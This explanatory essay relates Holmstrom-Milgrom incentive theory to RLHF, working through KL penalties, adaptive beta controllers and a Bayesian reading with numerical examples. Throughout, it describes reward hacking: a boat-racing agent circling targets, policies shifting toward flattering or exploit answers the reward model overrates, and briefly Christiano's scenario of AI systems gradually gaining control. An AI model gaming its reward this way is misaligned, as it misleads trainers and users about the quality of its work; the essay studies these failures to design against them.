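# KL penalties, early stopping and reward-model ensembles as weak incentives for trained AI systems

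## Weak bonuses in contracts and learned rewards in training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the language model trains to get high scores from the reward model. Because those scores only estimate what people want, a language model that trains on them hard enough tends to find bad answers that score well. Trainers usually limit the score's influence, commonly with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its earlier behaviour. They can also stop training early, or score each answer with several reward models (an ensemble) so that one model's mistakes count for less.

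Economists met a similar problem in pay. Many employees draw a flat salary even where the employer could easily count part of what they produce, which the simplest theory of incentives cannot explain. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) offered an explanation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*: a bonus for work that the employer can count pulls effort away from work that nobody can count. Economists call pay that rises little or not at all with measured performance a low-powered incentive. A KL penalty looks like the same remedy in training, but whether it is depends on how the two mechanisms work.

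### One task and one bonus

Economists call the employer the principal and the worker the agent. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), a Nobel lecture, sets out the single-task model, in which the agent chooses a level of effort e that the principal cannot see. The principal sees only measured performance, m = e + ε, where ε is luck or measurement error with mean zero and variance σ². Pay is linear, made up of a fixed salary plus a bonus rate α times m. Pay is flat when α = 0, and when α = 1 the agent keeps the full value of every extra unit of measured performance.

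The agent bears a cost of effort, ce²/2, and a cost of uncertain income, ½rα²σ². Each further unit of effort is more unpleasant than the last, and c sets how quickly the unpleasantness grows. In the second cost, α²σ² is the variance of the bonus and r measures the agent's aversion to risk. The agent works until the next unit of effort costs as much as it earns, ce = α, so e = α/c.

The principal has to cover both costs in the salary, or the agent will work elsewhere. The best contract is therefore the one with the largest total surplus:

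e − ce²/2 − ½rα²σ² = α/c − α²/(2c) − ½rα²σ²

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives 1/c − α/c − rασ² = 0, and so

α* = 1/(1 + rcσ²).

The best bonus is weaker when the agent is more risk-averse (higher r), the measure is noisier (higher σ²) or c is higher. The last holds because effort responds to the bonus at the rate 1/c, so when c is high, a stronger bonus produces little extra effort for the risk the agent has to carry. If rcσ² = 3, the best contract gives the agent a quarter of each extra unit. If the measure is perfect, σ² is zero and the best rate is 1.

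That last case is a problem for the single-task model, which implies that employers should attach a full-strength bonus to anything they can count accurately. Firms mostly don't pay that way, even though workers do respond to bonuses. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), its background paper for that year's economics prize, cites an auto glass company where output per worker rose 44 percent after a switch from fixed pay to piece rates. About half of the gain came from the average worker producing more, and the rest from more productive people choosing to work there. A field experiment at a tree-planting firm found gains above 20 percent.

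Linear pay has a justification beyond convenience. A salesperson who gets a lump-sum bonus for meeting a monthly target does best to delay sales until the next month if the target is far out of reach or already met. A constant rate per sale removes this incentive because the next sale always earns the same. Holmström and Milgrom had already proved in 1987 that linear pay is optimal in a model where the agent watches results come in and adjusts effort continuously.

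### Two tasks, only one of them measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is a teacher. Standardized tests measure basic skills fairly well but barely measure curiosity or creative thinking. Because the school can't tie a bonus to these unmeasured skills, it can only encourage teachers to spend time on them by reducing the bonus for test scores, so that teachers give up less pay when they do.

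Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best rate on the measured task:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ measure how much the principal gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast the agent's marginal cost rises with more of the same task, and C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. When C₁₂ is zero, the tasks do not interact and the formula reduces to the single-task result. When C₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete and the numerator shrinks. For example, suppose B₁ = B₂ = 1, C₂₂ = 1 and C₁₂ = 0.5, with a perfect measure of the first task. The best rate is then 0.5, compared with 1 in the single-task model, and none of the reduction is due to noise. If the unmeasured task matters enough, the best rate falls to zero or becomes negative. If the tasks help each other (C₁₂ below zero), the bonus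 should be stronger than the single-task model implies.

The case for completely flat pay comes from the extreme in which the agent finds both tasks equally tiring and cares only about total hours. Suppose the agent is content to work ten hours for a salary, and the result is worth √(t₁t₂) to the principal, where t₁ is the hours spent on the measured task and t₂ the hours spent on the other. An even split yields 5, eight hours on the measured task and two on the other yield √16 = 4, and all ten hours on the measured task yield 0.

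On a flat salary, the agent has no reason to prefer one split to another and will agree to spend five hours on each task. With a bonus of any size on the measured task, an hour there pays more than an hour on the other task and takes the same effort, so the agent spends all ten hours on it and the output is worth zero. The bonus may lengthen the day to twelve hours, but √(12 × 0) is still zero. A negative bonus also fails, because the agent abandons the measured task and works a shorter day. The best bonus rate is therefore zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for any job in which neglecting the unmeasured task leaves the principal with nothing. The proof holds even if the agent does not mind risk, so the result does not depend on flat pay insuring the agent against risk.

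In the ten-hour example, a small bonus does the same damage as a large one because any bonus is enough to make the agent prefer the measured task. The intermediate split of eight hours and two arises only when the tasks are imperfect substitutes or the agent cares a little about the unmeasured work. In those cases the first formula applies, and each reduction in the bonus reduces the damage somewhat.

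The argument also requires the agent to do some useful work on a flat salary, which pays nothing extra for another hour. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people take some pleasure in working up to a limit and need incentives only beyond it; the ten hours in the example are that limit. If the agent disliked every hour, they would do no work on flat pay, output would be zero with or without the bonus, and there would be no case for the salary. Single-task models usually leave out this baseline of willing work because it doesn't change their best contract, but with two tasks it determines which contract is best. The Royal Swedish Academy also allows that a worker may prefer some effort to complete idleness, but this is an assumption about people. The agent must also be willing to divide the hours as the principal asks.

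A variant in Holmström's lecture replaces the neglected task with manipulation. There is one measure, e₁ + e₂, where e₁ is the real work the principal values and e₂ is manipulation that raises the measure but produces nothing. The two activities cost the agent c₁e₁²/2 and c₂e₂²/2. A bonus rate of α then leads the agent to choose e₁ = α/c₁ and e₂ = α/c₂, and the best rate is c₂/(c₁ + c₂). This is one half if c₁ and c₂ are equal, and one tenth if c₂ is one ninth of c₁. The calculation includes no noise or risk. The bonus has to be weak because part of it pays for manipulation, and it should be weaker when manipulation is less costly to the agent.

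Holmström's real-world example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which rewarded branch managers heavily for selling extra products to existing customers. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The bank made about $2.6 million from these accounts and paid $185 million in penalties.

Firms that give up strong bonuses restrict what employees may do, for example by fixing their office hours and forbidding personal calls and work for competitors. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that such restrictions should tighten as the bonus weakens, because an agent with little to gain from the main task turns more readily to private business. A salesperson on commission can therefore have more freedom than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. In this theory, constraints and bonuses both steer the agent's effort, and an employer who cannot measure performance well will rely more on constraints.

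### Training on a learned reward

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and this distribution is its policy. The reference policy is the one the model has before reinforcement learning starts, after it has learned from a very large body of text and usually from example answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper on the limits of KL penalties, uses π for the policy in training, π₀ for the reference policy and U for the score that training maximizes.

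The reward model learns its score from comparisons in which people see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. The model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, and training adjusts it to give preferred responses higher numbers than rejected ones. In the usual version, if two scores differ by d, the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring response is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a difference of 2 gives about 88 percent. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, the score has no natural zero or unit.

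Reinforcement learning then runs in a loop, which the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes for the widely used algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization). The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Over many rounds, the policy moves away from π₀ towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

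The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility the designers want and X is the reward error. Nobody observes V during training, although experimenters often use a larger "gold" reward model as a substitute for it. Suppose a sober answer has V = 3 and X = 0, while a flattering one has V = 1 and X = 3. Their proxy rewards are 3 and 4, so training shifts probability to the flattering answer. This can happen even if errors average to zero over ordinary responses, because training soon moves away from those toward responses with high U. A response can have a high U because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

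Reward hacking, which is older than language models, is getting a high proxy reward through behaviour the designers did not want. OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing game with the game's points as its reward, and the system scored highly by circling around a group of targets without ever finishing the race. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RLHF typically includes a KL penalty because a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The penalty subtracts β from the reward for each unit of KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy π has moved from the reference policy π₀.

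More and better comparisons improve the reward model, but they don't remove all its errors. The reward model learns from a finite set of judgments, made by people who get tired and miss things, about responses that some earlier policy produced. Training then moves the policy towards responses unlike those, where the scores are extrapolations. A more general reason not to rely on fixing the reward model alone comes from the study of contracts.

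### Incomplete contracts, incomplete rewards

A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts never do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argued that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons. Designers cannot think of every contingency, and it takes time and money to work out and code the ones they do think of. Some things they care about cannot be put into a reward with known techniques, just as some promises cannot be put into a contract because no court could verify them. Designers may also leave gaps on purpose and plan to revise the reward later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that the sensible question is how to design well under that limitation.

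One of their answers is the multitask lesson. A designer may think of fetching coffee as one task when it is two, getting the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. For a self-driving car, speed within the limit is easy to reward, but making room for other drivers is hard to reward. If the reward for cooperative driving is unreliable, the designer may have to set the reward for speed below the level that would be best for speed alone. In some cases the designer should leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether, just as the best bonus in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is sometimes zero.

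Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also point out a difference between human agents and AI systems. Human agents have interests of their own, and economists design pay to bring those interests into line. An AI system gets its objective from its designer. They argue that conflict still arises when the stated reward differs from what people value, because a system optimizing that reward acts against people where the two differ, whether or not it has anything like a plan.

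The other difference is that law and custom fill the gaps in a human worker's contract but not in a robot's reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from earlier work on AI accidents, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later finds a vase in its path. Its reward covers only boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human mover whose contract also covers only boxes walks around the vase. The mover knows that breaking it could bring a bill, a bad reputation or embarrassment, and so reads the contract as if it contained a clause about vases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that robust alignment will need some similar access to norms from outside the reward.

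A language model in RLHF falls somewhere between the robot and the mover. Its reference policy is trained on human writing, and usually on examples of good answers, so it already reflects many norms that no reward model scores. Although the model has no career to protect, it behaves usefully before it receives any reward, much like the salaried worker who works some hours willingly.

Some later work makes the incentive theory more formal. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's contribution as "mostly a conceptual framework" and sets up an explicit optimization problem between a principal and a language model. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the 1991 multitask result directly to reward hacking, arguing that the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent in AI. *Power and Limitations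 of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) notes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used the principal-agent framework in 2020 to study rewards that leave out part of what people value.

The most concrete result is about classifiers, not language models, and unlike most uses of the analogy, it is something an engineer could act on. Engineers often train a classifier with extra weight on the mistakes that people mind most. In *Misaligned by Design*, economists treat the classifier as having two tasks under a single incentive: learning to tell cases apart and choosing a label. The extra weight gives the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive to learn. In both applications they examined, it was better to train without the weighting and adjust the predictions afterwards.

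The economist Robin Hanson and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagree about what principal-agent theory implies for AI risk in general. Their dispute concerns agency rents, meaning whatever an agent obtains beyond the minimum that would keep it in the job. Christiano described a scenario in which AI systems gradually gain control by pursuing measurable proxies. Hanson read this as an agency problem with enormous rents, and argued that the economic literature gives strong evidence against rents of that size. Christiano replied that ordinary rents would be enough. In his view, AI systems would gain influence by collecting them, and people would lose out later, through competition or conflict that no contract covers.

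The literature gives Hanson's objection less support than it needs. Its models nearly always assume that contracts are enforceable and that the principal reasons at least as well as the agent, and their conclusions tend to change when the details of the task change. Most important for reward hacking, they usually assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so small losses in such a model are no evidence about a designer who overlooked one. The principal in Holmström's manipulation example knows that faking is possible and how hard it is, and can compute the right bonus. Someone who sets a KL penalty is in a position closer to that of the designers of the boat-racing reward, who did not know that circling was an option.

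Managers have lately in turn borrowed from AI training. *What AI Can Teach Us About Designing Better KPIs*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, recommends that firms use early stopping to counter the gaming of performance indicators, by reassessing an indicator before people over-optimize it.

The multitask model does not establish that a KL penalty works as a weak bonus. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's advice is about which outcomes to reward and how strongly, whereas a KL penalty leaves the proxy reward as it is, errors included, and penalizes movement away from π₀. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it "a last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the policy can go in pursuit of a faulty score without correcting the score. That seems at least as similar to the office rule as to the smaller commission.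 On either reading, the reference policy must already do useful work, since a strong penalty keeps the trained policy close to it. The ten-hour example also gives a reason to doubt that weakening an incentive must help gradually, because the output there is worth nothing at every positive bonus rate and recovers only at zero.

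## How a KL penalty sets the strength of the incentive

In the ten-hour example, a bonus of any size moves all ten hours because the worker loses nothing by moving an hour from one task to the other. A KL penalty grows as the trained policy moves away from the reference policy, slowly at first and then faster, so a weak incentive produces only a small change in behaviour. Whether that change is an improvement depends on the errors in the reward and on the penalty strength, β.

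### What the penalty measures

For a given prompt, let π(y) and π₀(y) be the probabilities that the trained policy and the reference policy give to a response y. The KL divergence, named after Kullback and Leibler, is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The KL divergence compares the probability the trained policy gives a response with the probability the reference policy gives it. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over the trained policy's own responses and measured in nats. It is zero when the policies are identical and positive otherwise. There are too many possible responses to sum over, so trainers estimate the average from samples. In *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes generating a response with the policy in training, adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens (word fragments) under each policy, and subtracting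 the reference policy's total from the trained policy's.

To see how large a nat is, suppose the trained policy keeps only a fraction p of the reference policy's output, without changing the relative probabilities of the responses it keeps. Each remaining response becomes 1/p times as likely, so the divergence is ln(1/p). Discarding half of the reference policy's output gives a divergence of 0.69 nats. Ten nats are enough to restrict the policy to a kind of response that the reference policy produces about once in 22,000 attempts.

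The measure is asymmetric because it averages over what the trained policy produces, leaving out what it has stopped producing. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on stabilizing reinforcement learning, points out that a policy can collapse onto a few shortcuts without a high penalty if the reference policy already produces them. If a shortcut appears in 5 percent of the reference policy's answers, using it every time gives a KL divergence of about 3 nats.

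### The tilted policy

Training with a KL penalty maximizes

J(π) = E[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where E[U] is the average proxy reward of the trained policy's responses. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, implemented this at OpenAI by changing the reward for each response from U(y) to U(y) − β·ln[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The best policy has a simple form. Fix a prompt and maximize J subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, with a Lagrange multiplier μ for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

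U(y) − β(ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + μ = 0.

Since β and μ are the same for every response, ln π(y) must equal ln π₀(y) + U(y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials,

π\*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(U(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y)·exp(U(y)/β).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the same steps. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the proxy reward, then divides by Z so that the results add up to 1. This is usually called a tilt. When rewards have heavy tails, Z can be infinite, and then no tilted policy exists.

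The derivative also shows that the tilt stops at the optimum, where the penalized reward U(y) − β·ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] is the same for every response. While one response has a higher penalized reward than the others, moving probability to it raises J. This also raises its log-ratio, and therefore its penalty, until its penalized reward is no higher than the others'.

An identity in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that there is only one such optimum:

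J(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π\*)

The first term does not depend on the policy being trained, and the second is zero only when π = π\*. Training with the penalty therefore amounts to imitating a single target policy, π\*, which the reference policy, the reward and β determine in advance.

The target depends on the scores U and the coefficient β only through the ratio U/β, so doubling every score and β together leaves the best policy unchanged. We therefore can't tell how strong a penalty of β = 0.1 is without knowing the scale of the scores. Ziegler and colleagues set that scale by normalizing their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's output.

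Real training only approximates the target. To generate from it exactly, a language model would have to sum over every possible continuation before choosing each token. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call this computationally prohibitive in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. On a small task with a known reward for positive sentiment, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the best attainable reward at each KL divergence by reweighting samples from the reference policy. After training on two million continuations, their policy's reward was still well below that estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

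A model that cannot represent the target distribution may settle on a very different one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with bigram models, in which each token depends only on the one before. Across eight random base models, training with a KL penalty pushed the share of valid outputs towards 100 percent but removed nearly all their variety. Other bigram models could have matched the target distribution more closely than the trained ones did.

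### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference policy gives a plain answer with probability 0.90, an improved answer with probability 0.099, and an exploit with probability 0.001. The exploit is a bad answer that the reward model greatly overrates. The proxy rewards of the three answers are 0, 1 and 4, and their true utilities are 0, 1 and −5.

At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the three probabilities by e⁰ = 1, e¹ = 2.72 and e⁴ = 54.6. The products are 0.900, 0.269 and 0.055, which add up to Z = 1.224. Dividing by Z gives the new probabilities, 0.735, 0.220 and 0.045. The three log-ratios are then −0.20, 0.80 and 3.80, so the penalized reward is the same for each answer, 0.20, as it should be at the optimum. The same calculation for other values of β gives this table.

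| β | Plain | Improved | Exploit | KL (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.103 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 0.874 | 0.123 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.134 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 0.841 | 0.152 | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.180 | 0.118 |
| 1 | 0.735 | 0.220 | 0.045 | 0.196 | 0.398 | −0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.195 | 0.159 | 0.646 | 3.96 | 2.74 | −3.07 |

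The proxy reward rises throughout the table as the penalty weakens, but the true utility peaks at a β just above 2. Below about β = 1.3, the trained policy is worse than the reference policy it started from.

For any tilted policy, expected true utility changes with 1/β at a rate equal to the covariance of U and V under that policy, which explains the turning point. Lowering β slightly therefore raises expected true utility as long as, among the responses the policy now gives, those that score higher also tend to be better. The covariance is positive under the reference policy, at 0.069, because the improved answer is 99 times as common as the exploit. As β falls, the exploit gains on the improved answer. At β = 4, about 94 percent of the probability that leaves the plain answer goes to the improved one, but at β = 0.5 only about 8 percent does.

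In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar case with one good output and many rare bad ones. The true utility is 0 for the good output and −1 for each bad one. The reward model scores the good output 0 and each bad one γ, and the reference policy produces a bad one with probability ε. After tilting, the bad outputs have more than half the probability once β falls below γ/ln[(1 − ε)/ε]. For ε = 0.001 and γ = 4, that threshold is about 0.58. Yet the reward model looks excellent on the reference policy's output, where its average error is only 0.005.

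An engineer who checked that reward model on a few hundred samples would probably find nothing wrong and might conclude that a small β was safe. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose correcting the reward model before training, using expert labels on outputs from a distribution that covers the policies training could plausibly reach. This reduced reward hacking in experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, but using labels on the reference policy's outputs did not.

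Khalaf and colleagues list four patterns. Expected true utility may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state a theorem that, when true utility is a function of the proxy score, its expected value changes direction at most once. This holds for the three answers above, where V rises and then falls as U increases, but not for every such function. Suppose four answers have proxy rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and true utilities of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the reference policy gives the last three with probabilities of 10⁻², 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹². As β shrinks, expected true utility rises above 0.8, falls below 0.2 and then rises above 0.9. A trainer who sees true utility start to fall therefore cannot be certain that it will keep falling, although the proxy reward would not reveal a later recovery.

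### A penalty or a budget

Instead of penalizing the KL divergence, a trainer could limit it by maximizing E[U] subject to KL(π‖π₀) ≤ ε, where ε is in nats. The two problems have the same solutions, because introducing a multiplier β for the limit turns the constrained problem into the penalized one.

β is then the price of the last nat, that is, the amount of proxy reward that a slightly larger budget would add per nat. In the example, a budget of 0.022 nats gives the same policy as β = 2, and raising the budget by 0.001 nats would add about 0.002 to the expected proxy reward.

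*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves the correspondence for a related constraint, on how a model divides its answers among different perspectives. For every tolerance above zero and below the divergence of the unconstrained optimum, some penalty gives the same unique solution as the constraint, and the divergence of that solution equals the tolerance. If the tolerance is larger, the constraint has no effect and no penalty is needed. A tolerance of exactly zero generally requires an infinitely strong penalty. In the three-answer example, the proxy-maximizing policy always gives the exploit, at a divergence of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, so a budget of 7 nats would not constrain it.

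A budget has the practical advantage that it does not depend on the scale of the reward. It also makes training runs comparable. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β during training:

error = (measured KL − target) / target, cut off at −0.2 and 0.2

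new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 10 nats and the divergence is 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1 percent. At 15 nats the raw error is 0.5, which the cut-off reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2 percent, the largest step the rule allows. Doubling β takes about 35 such steps. When the divergence is below the target, β falls and the policy is freer to move away from the reference model.

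Ziegler and colleagues set a KL target of 6 nats when training a model to write vivid descriptions and 10 nats for positive sentiment. For summarization, they fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

The idea of adjusting β to keep the divergence near a target came from PPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) includes a variant that halves β when the divergence is below two thirds of the target and doubles it when the divergence is above one and a half times the target. The variant measures divergence from the policy just before each update, so it limits the size of each step but not the total distance from the reference policy. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* implements a later version of this method, with a starting coefficient and a target. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, reports that most trainers have since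 gone back to a small fixed β or to none.

A controller adjusts β based only on how far the policy has moved. If the policy moves quickly towards an exploit, β rises, but it rises just as much when the policy moves as quickly towards a better way to answer. If the policy stops moving because it has already learned everything useful in the reward, β falls until the policy moves the rest of the distance the target allows, which in the three-answer example would be towards the exploit. A target of 0.02 nats would be close to ideal in that example and a target of 0.2 would cancel the whole benefit of training, but the controller measures nothing that distinguishes the two.

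### Training as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that reward maximization is the wrong description of training with a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring response, even if the reward contains no errors. They call this distribution collapse. Its symptoms are repetition and a loss of fluency and variety, which researchers have observed in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a user may want only the best translation, but a full distribution can also show how uncertain the model is.

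The tilted policy has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy π₀ as the prior, exp(U/β) as the evidence and π\* as the posterior. Their derivation sets β to 1 and requires rewards to be at most zero, so exp(U) can be read as the probability that a response counts as optimal. Subtracting 4 from every reward in the three-answer example meets that condition without changing the policy. The rewards become −4, −3 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.018, 0.050 and 1. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001 and rescaling gives 0.735, 0.220 and 0.045, as in the β = 1 row of the table.

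The penalized objective appears when one tries to explain why a response drawn from the prior would count as optimal. The log-probability of that event is ln Σ π₀(y)·exp(U(y)). Multiplying and dividing each term by π(y) turns the sum into an average over the trained policy's responses, and since the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms,

ln Σ π₀(y)·exp(U(y)) ≥ E[U] − KL(π‖π₀).

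The right-hand side is J with β = 1. In variational inference, statisticians maximize a bound of this kind to approximate a posterior they cannot compute. Korbak and colleagues conclude that RLHF with a KL penalty does the same.

On this reading, β sets how heavily the evidence counts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that with no penalty the update would be infinite. Halving β squares every value of exp(U/β), which has the same effect as counting the same evidence twice, as if it came from two independent reports. At β = 0.5, the policy in the example changes as though a second, independent judge had also given the exploit a score of 4.

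Korbak and colleagues value the Bayesian reading because it separates choosing a target distribution from reaching it. A trainer can fail at either. At β = 0.5, the trainer fails only at choosing the target, since the posterior is a correct inference from bad evidence. The reading explains how a KL penalty preserves the fluency of the reference policy, but it gives no reason to expect high true utility from a policy trained on a faulty reward. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that models can exploit the flaws of reward models, and that their account offers little guidance on settings such as β.

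A KL penalty does not always preserve variety. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that under common settings the target distribution is itself concentrated on a small part of the possible responses, so even a perfectly trained policy would lack variety. One such setting is a weak penalty, which turns modest differences in reward into enormous differences in probability. Another is a reward that gives every correct answer the same score. The target distribution then scales the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so an answer that was 99 times as common as another remains 99 times as common. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward collapse to maximizing expected reward, a pressure that a KL term can counter if β is carefully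 tuned but cannot remove. Korbak and colleagues are right that the penalty changes the problem from finding the single best response to matching a distribution, but when β is small, that distribution may be nearly as narrow as a single response.

The Bayesian and incentive readings of the KL penalty describe the same policy but differ on how to choose the penalty coefficient β. The Bayesian reading treats the reward as evidence, so β should reflect how reliable the reward is, while under the incentive reading β should balance the gain from pursuing the score against the distortion this causes. Both imply a larger β for a less trustworthy reward model.

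### 1/β as a bonus rate

Dividing the objective by β does not change which policy is best:

J/β = (1/β)·E[U] − KL(π‖π₀)

In this form, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy has a fixed weight and the proxy reward is multiplied by 1/β, so a large β acts like a small bonus. In the original form, the reward keeps its full weight and β multiplies the penalty, so raising β is more like an employer tightening an office rule. An employee would notice the difference between a smaller commission and a stricter rule because they affect income differently. A policy has no income, and both forms of the objective produce the same behaviour.

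The match with the pay model becomes exact if the responses vary in a simple way. Suppose that two features describe each response, x₁ for accuracy and x₂ for flattery. Under the reference policy they are independent and normally distributed with variance σ², which here means how widely the policy's behaviour varies (in the pay model it was noise in the measure). Let the proxy reward be U = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, or a·x for short. Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(a·x/β) leaves its variance alone and moves its mean by

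aσ²/β.

The divergence is the squared length of this shift divided by 2σ². Training therefore has the same solution as the problem of an agent who earns a bonus at rate α = 1/β and has a quadratic cost of effort with c = 1/σ². The agent's effort in the pay model was α/c, which here is σ²/β for each unit of reward.

Suppose the reward model weights flattery twice as heavily as accuracy, so that a = (1, 2), and let σ² = 1. At β = 2, accuracy rises by 0.5 and flattery by 1. At β = 1, they rise by 1 and 2. Flattery rises twice as much as accuracy at every value of β, so β affects the size of the distortion but not its direction. If the features vary by different amounts or are correlated, the direction is no longer that of a, but it still does not depend on β. In Holmström's manipulation example, real work and faking likewise grow in a fixed proportion as the bonus rises.

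The same formulas imply that the expected proxy reward grows in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Anthropic researchers had found that this relationship holds approximately throughout RLHF training, so Korbak and colleagues mention it as something their account has yet to explain. When the proxy reward is normally distributed, the relationship holds exactly, but across fully trained policies with different values of β rather than across successive stages of one run.

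The best choice of β depends on the true utility V. If V is also linear, for example V = x₁ − 0.25x₂, training changes its average by 0.5/β. This gain grows without limit as β shrinks, so it is best to have no penalty. The policy becomes extremely flattering, but by assumption its gains in accuracy always outweigh the flattery. If instead V = x₁ − x₂, the change is −1/β, so it is better not to train the policy at all. An intermediate β is not the best choice in either case.

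An intermediate value of β can be best only if the trade-off gets worse as the policy moves further from the reference model. This can happen because V is curved. Suppose V = x₁ − 0.25x₂ − 0.05(x₁² + x₂²), so that extreme values of either feature lower V, and both averages start at zero. The change in expected V is then 0.5/β − 0.25/β², which is largest at β = 1, returns to zero at β = 0.5 and is negative below that. It can also happen because of an exploit, as in the three-answer example. There, the mix of good and bad changes depends on β because the exploit gains probability much faster than the improved answer as β falls.

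In Holmström's manipulation example, by contrast, a weak bonus is best even though real work has a constant value, because the employer has to compensate the worker for effort. We can imitate this by counting the KL divergence as a loss to the designers. With V = x₁, U = x₁ + x₂ and σ² = 1, the surplus is then 1/β − 1/β², and the best bonus rate, 1/β, is one half, which is Holmström's answer when faking and real work are equally costly. But nobody has to compensate a policy for moving during training. The designers want a small divergence only because of what a large one might do to V, so part of the economic case for weak incentives does not apply to training.

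A policy also bears no income risk, which was the reason for weakening the bonus when the measure was noisy. Only systematic errors give a reason to raise β, because noise that averages out across responses may slow training but does not change the tilted policy.

The designers of a training run also control things that an employer has to accept. How tiring a task is depends on the worker, whereas the designers choose the reference policy, the way of measuring distance and the price of moving. Ziegler and colleagues took advantage of this. In their style experiments, people judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, and the KL term was there to keep it coherent and on topic. Without it, they write, maximizing the sentiment reward would have produced incoherent text. Expanding the penalized reward shows why this works:

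U(y) + β·ln π₀(y) − β·ln π(y)

The middle term rewards text that is likely under the reference policy, and the last rewards variety. The penalty therefore dilutes the bonus for cheerfulness and also adds a crude measure of a task that the human judges did not score. Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer cannot add such a measure because the employer has no measure of the second task at all.

The reference policy corresponds to the salaried worker's good default conduct. Starting from that policy, a small incentive changes expected true utility by roughly the covariance of U and V under the policy, divided by β. If that covariance is positive, some sufficiently weak incentive is better than none, a conclusion the ten-hour example did not allow. Whether the reference policy's conduct is good enough to fall back on is a separate question, since the policy learned largely by imitating people.

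### Unscored work in AI training

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, by Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang, applies the multitask model to AI. It does not mention KL penalties, but its central quantity seems at first to be what a KL penalty would control.

Wang and Huang start from five axioms. The first four are that the quality of a system's work has N dimensions, that evaluation covers only K of them (K < N), that the system responds to evaluation, and that its resources are limited. The fifth is that a system that can combine tools has new dimensions of quality for the ways the tools interact, so the total number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Ten tools, for example, form 45 pairs. Wang and Huang infer that evaluation will cover a shrinking share of what matters unless spending on it also grows quadratically.

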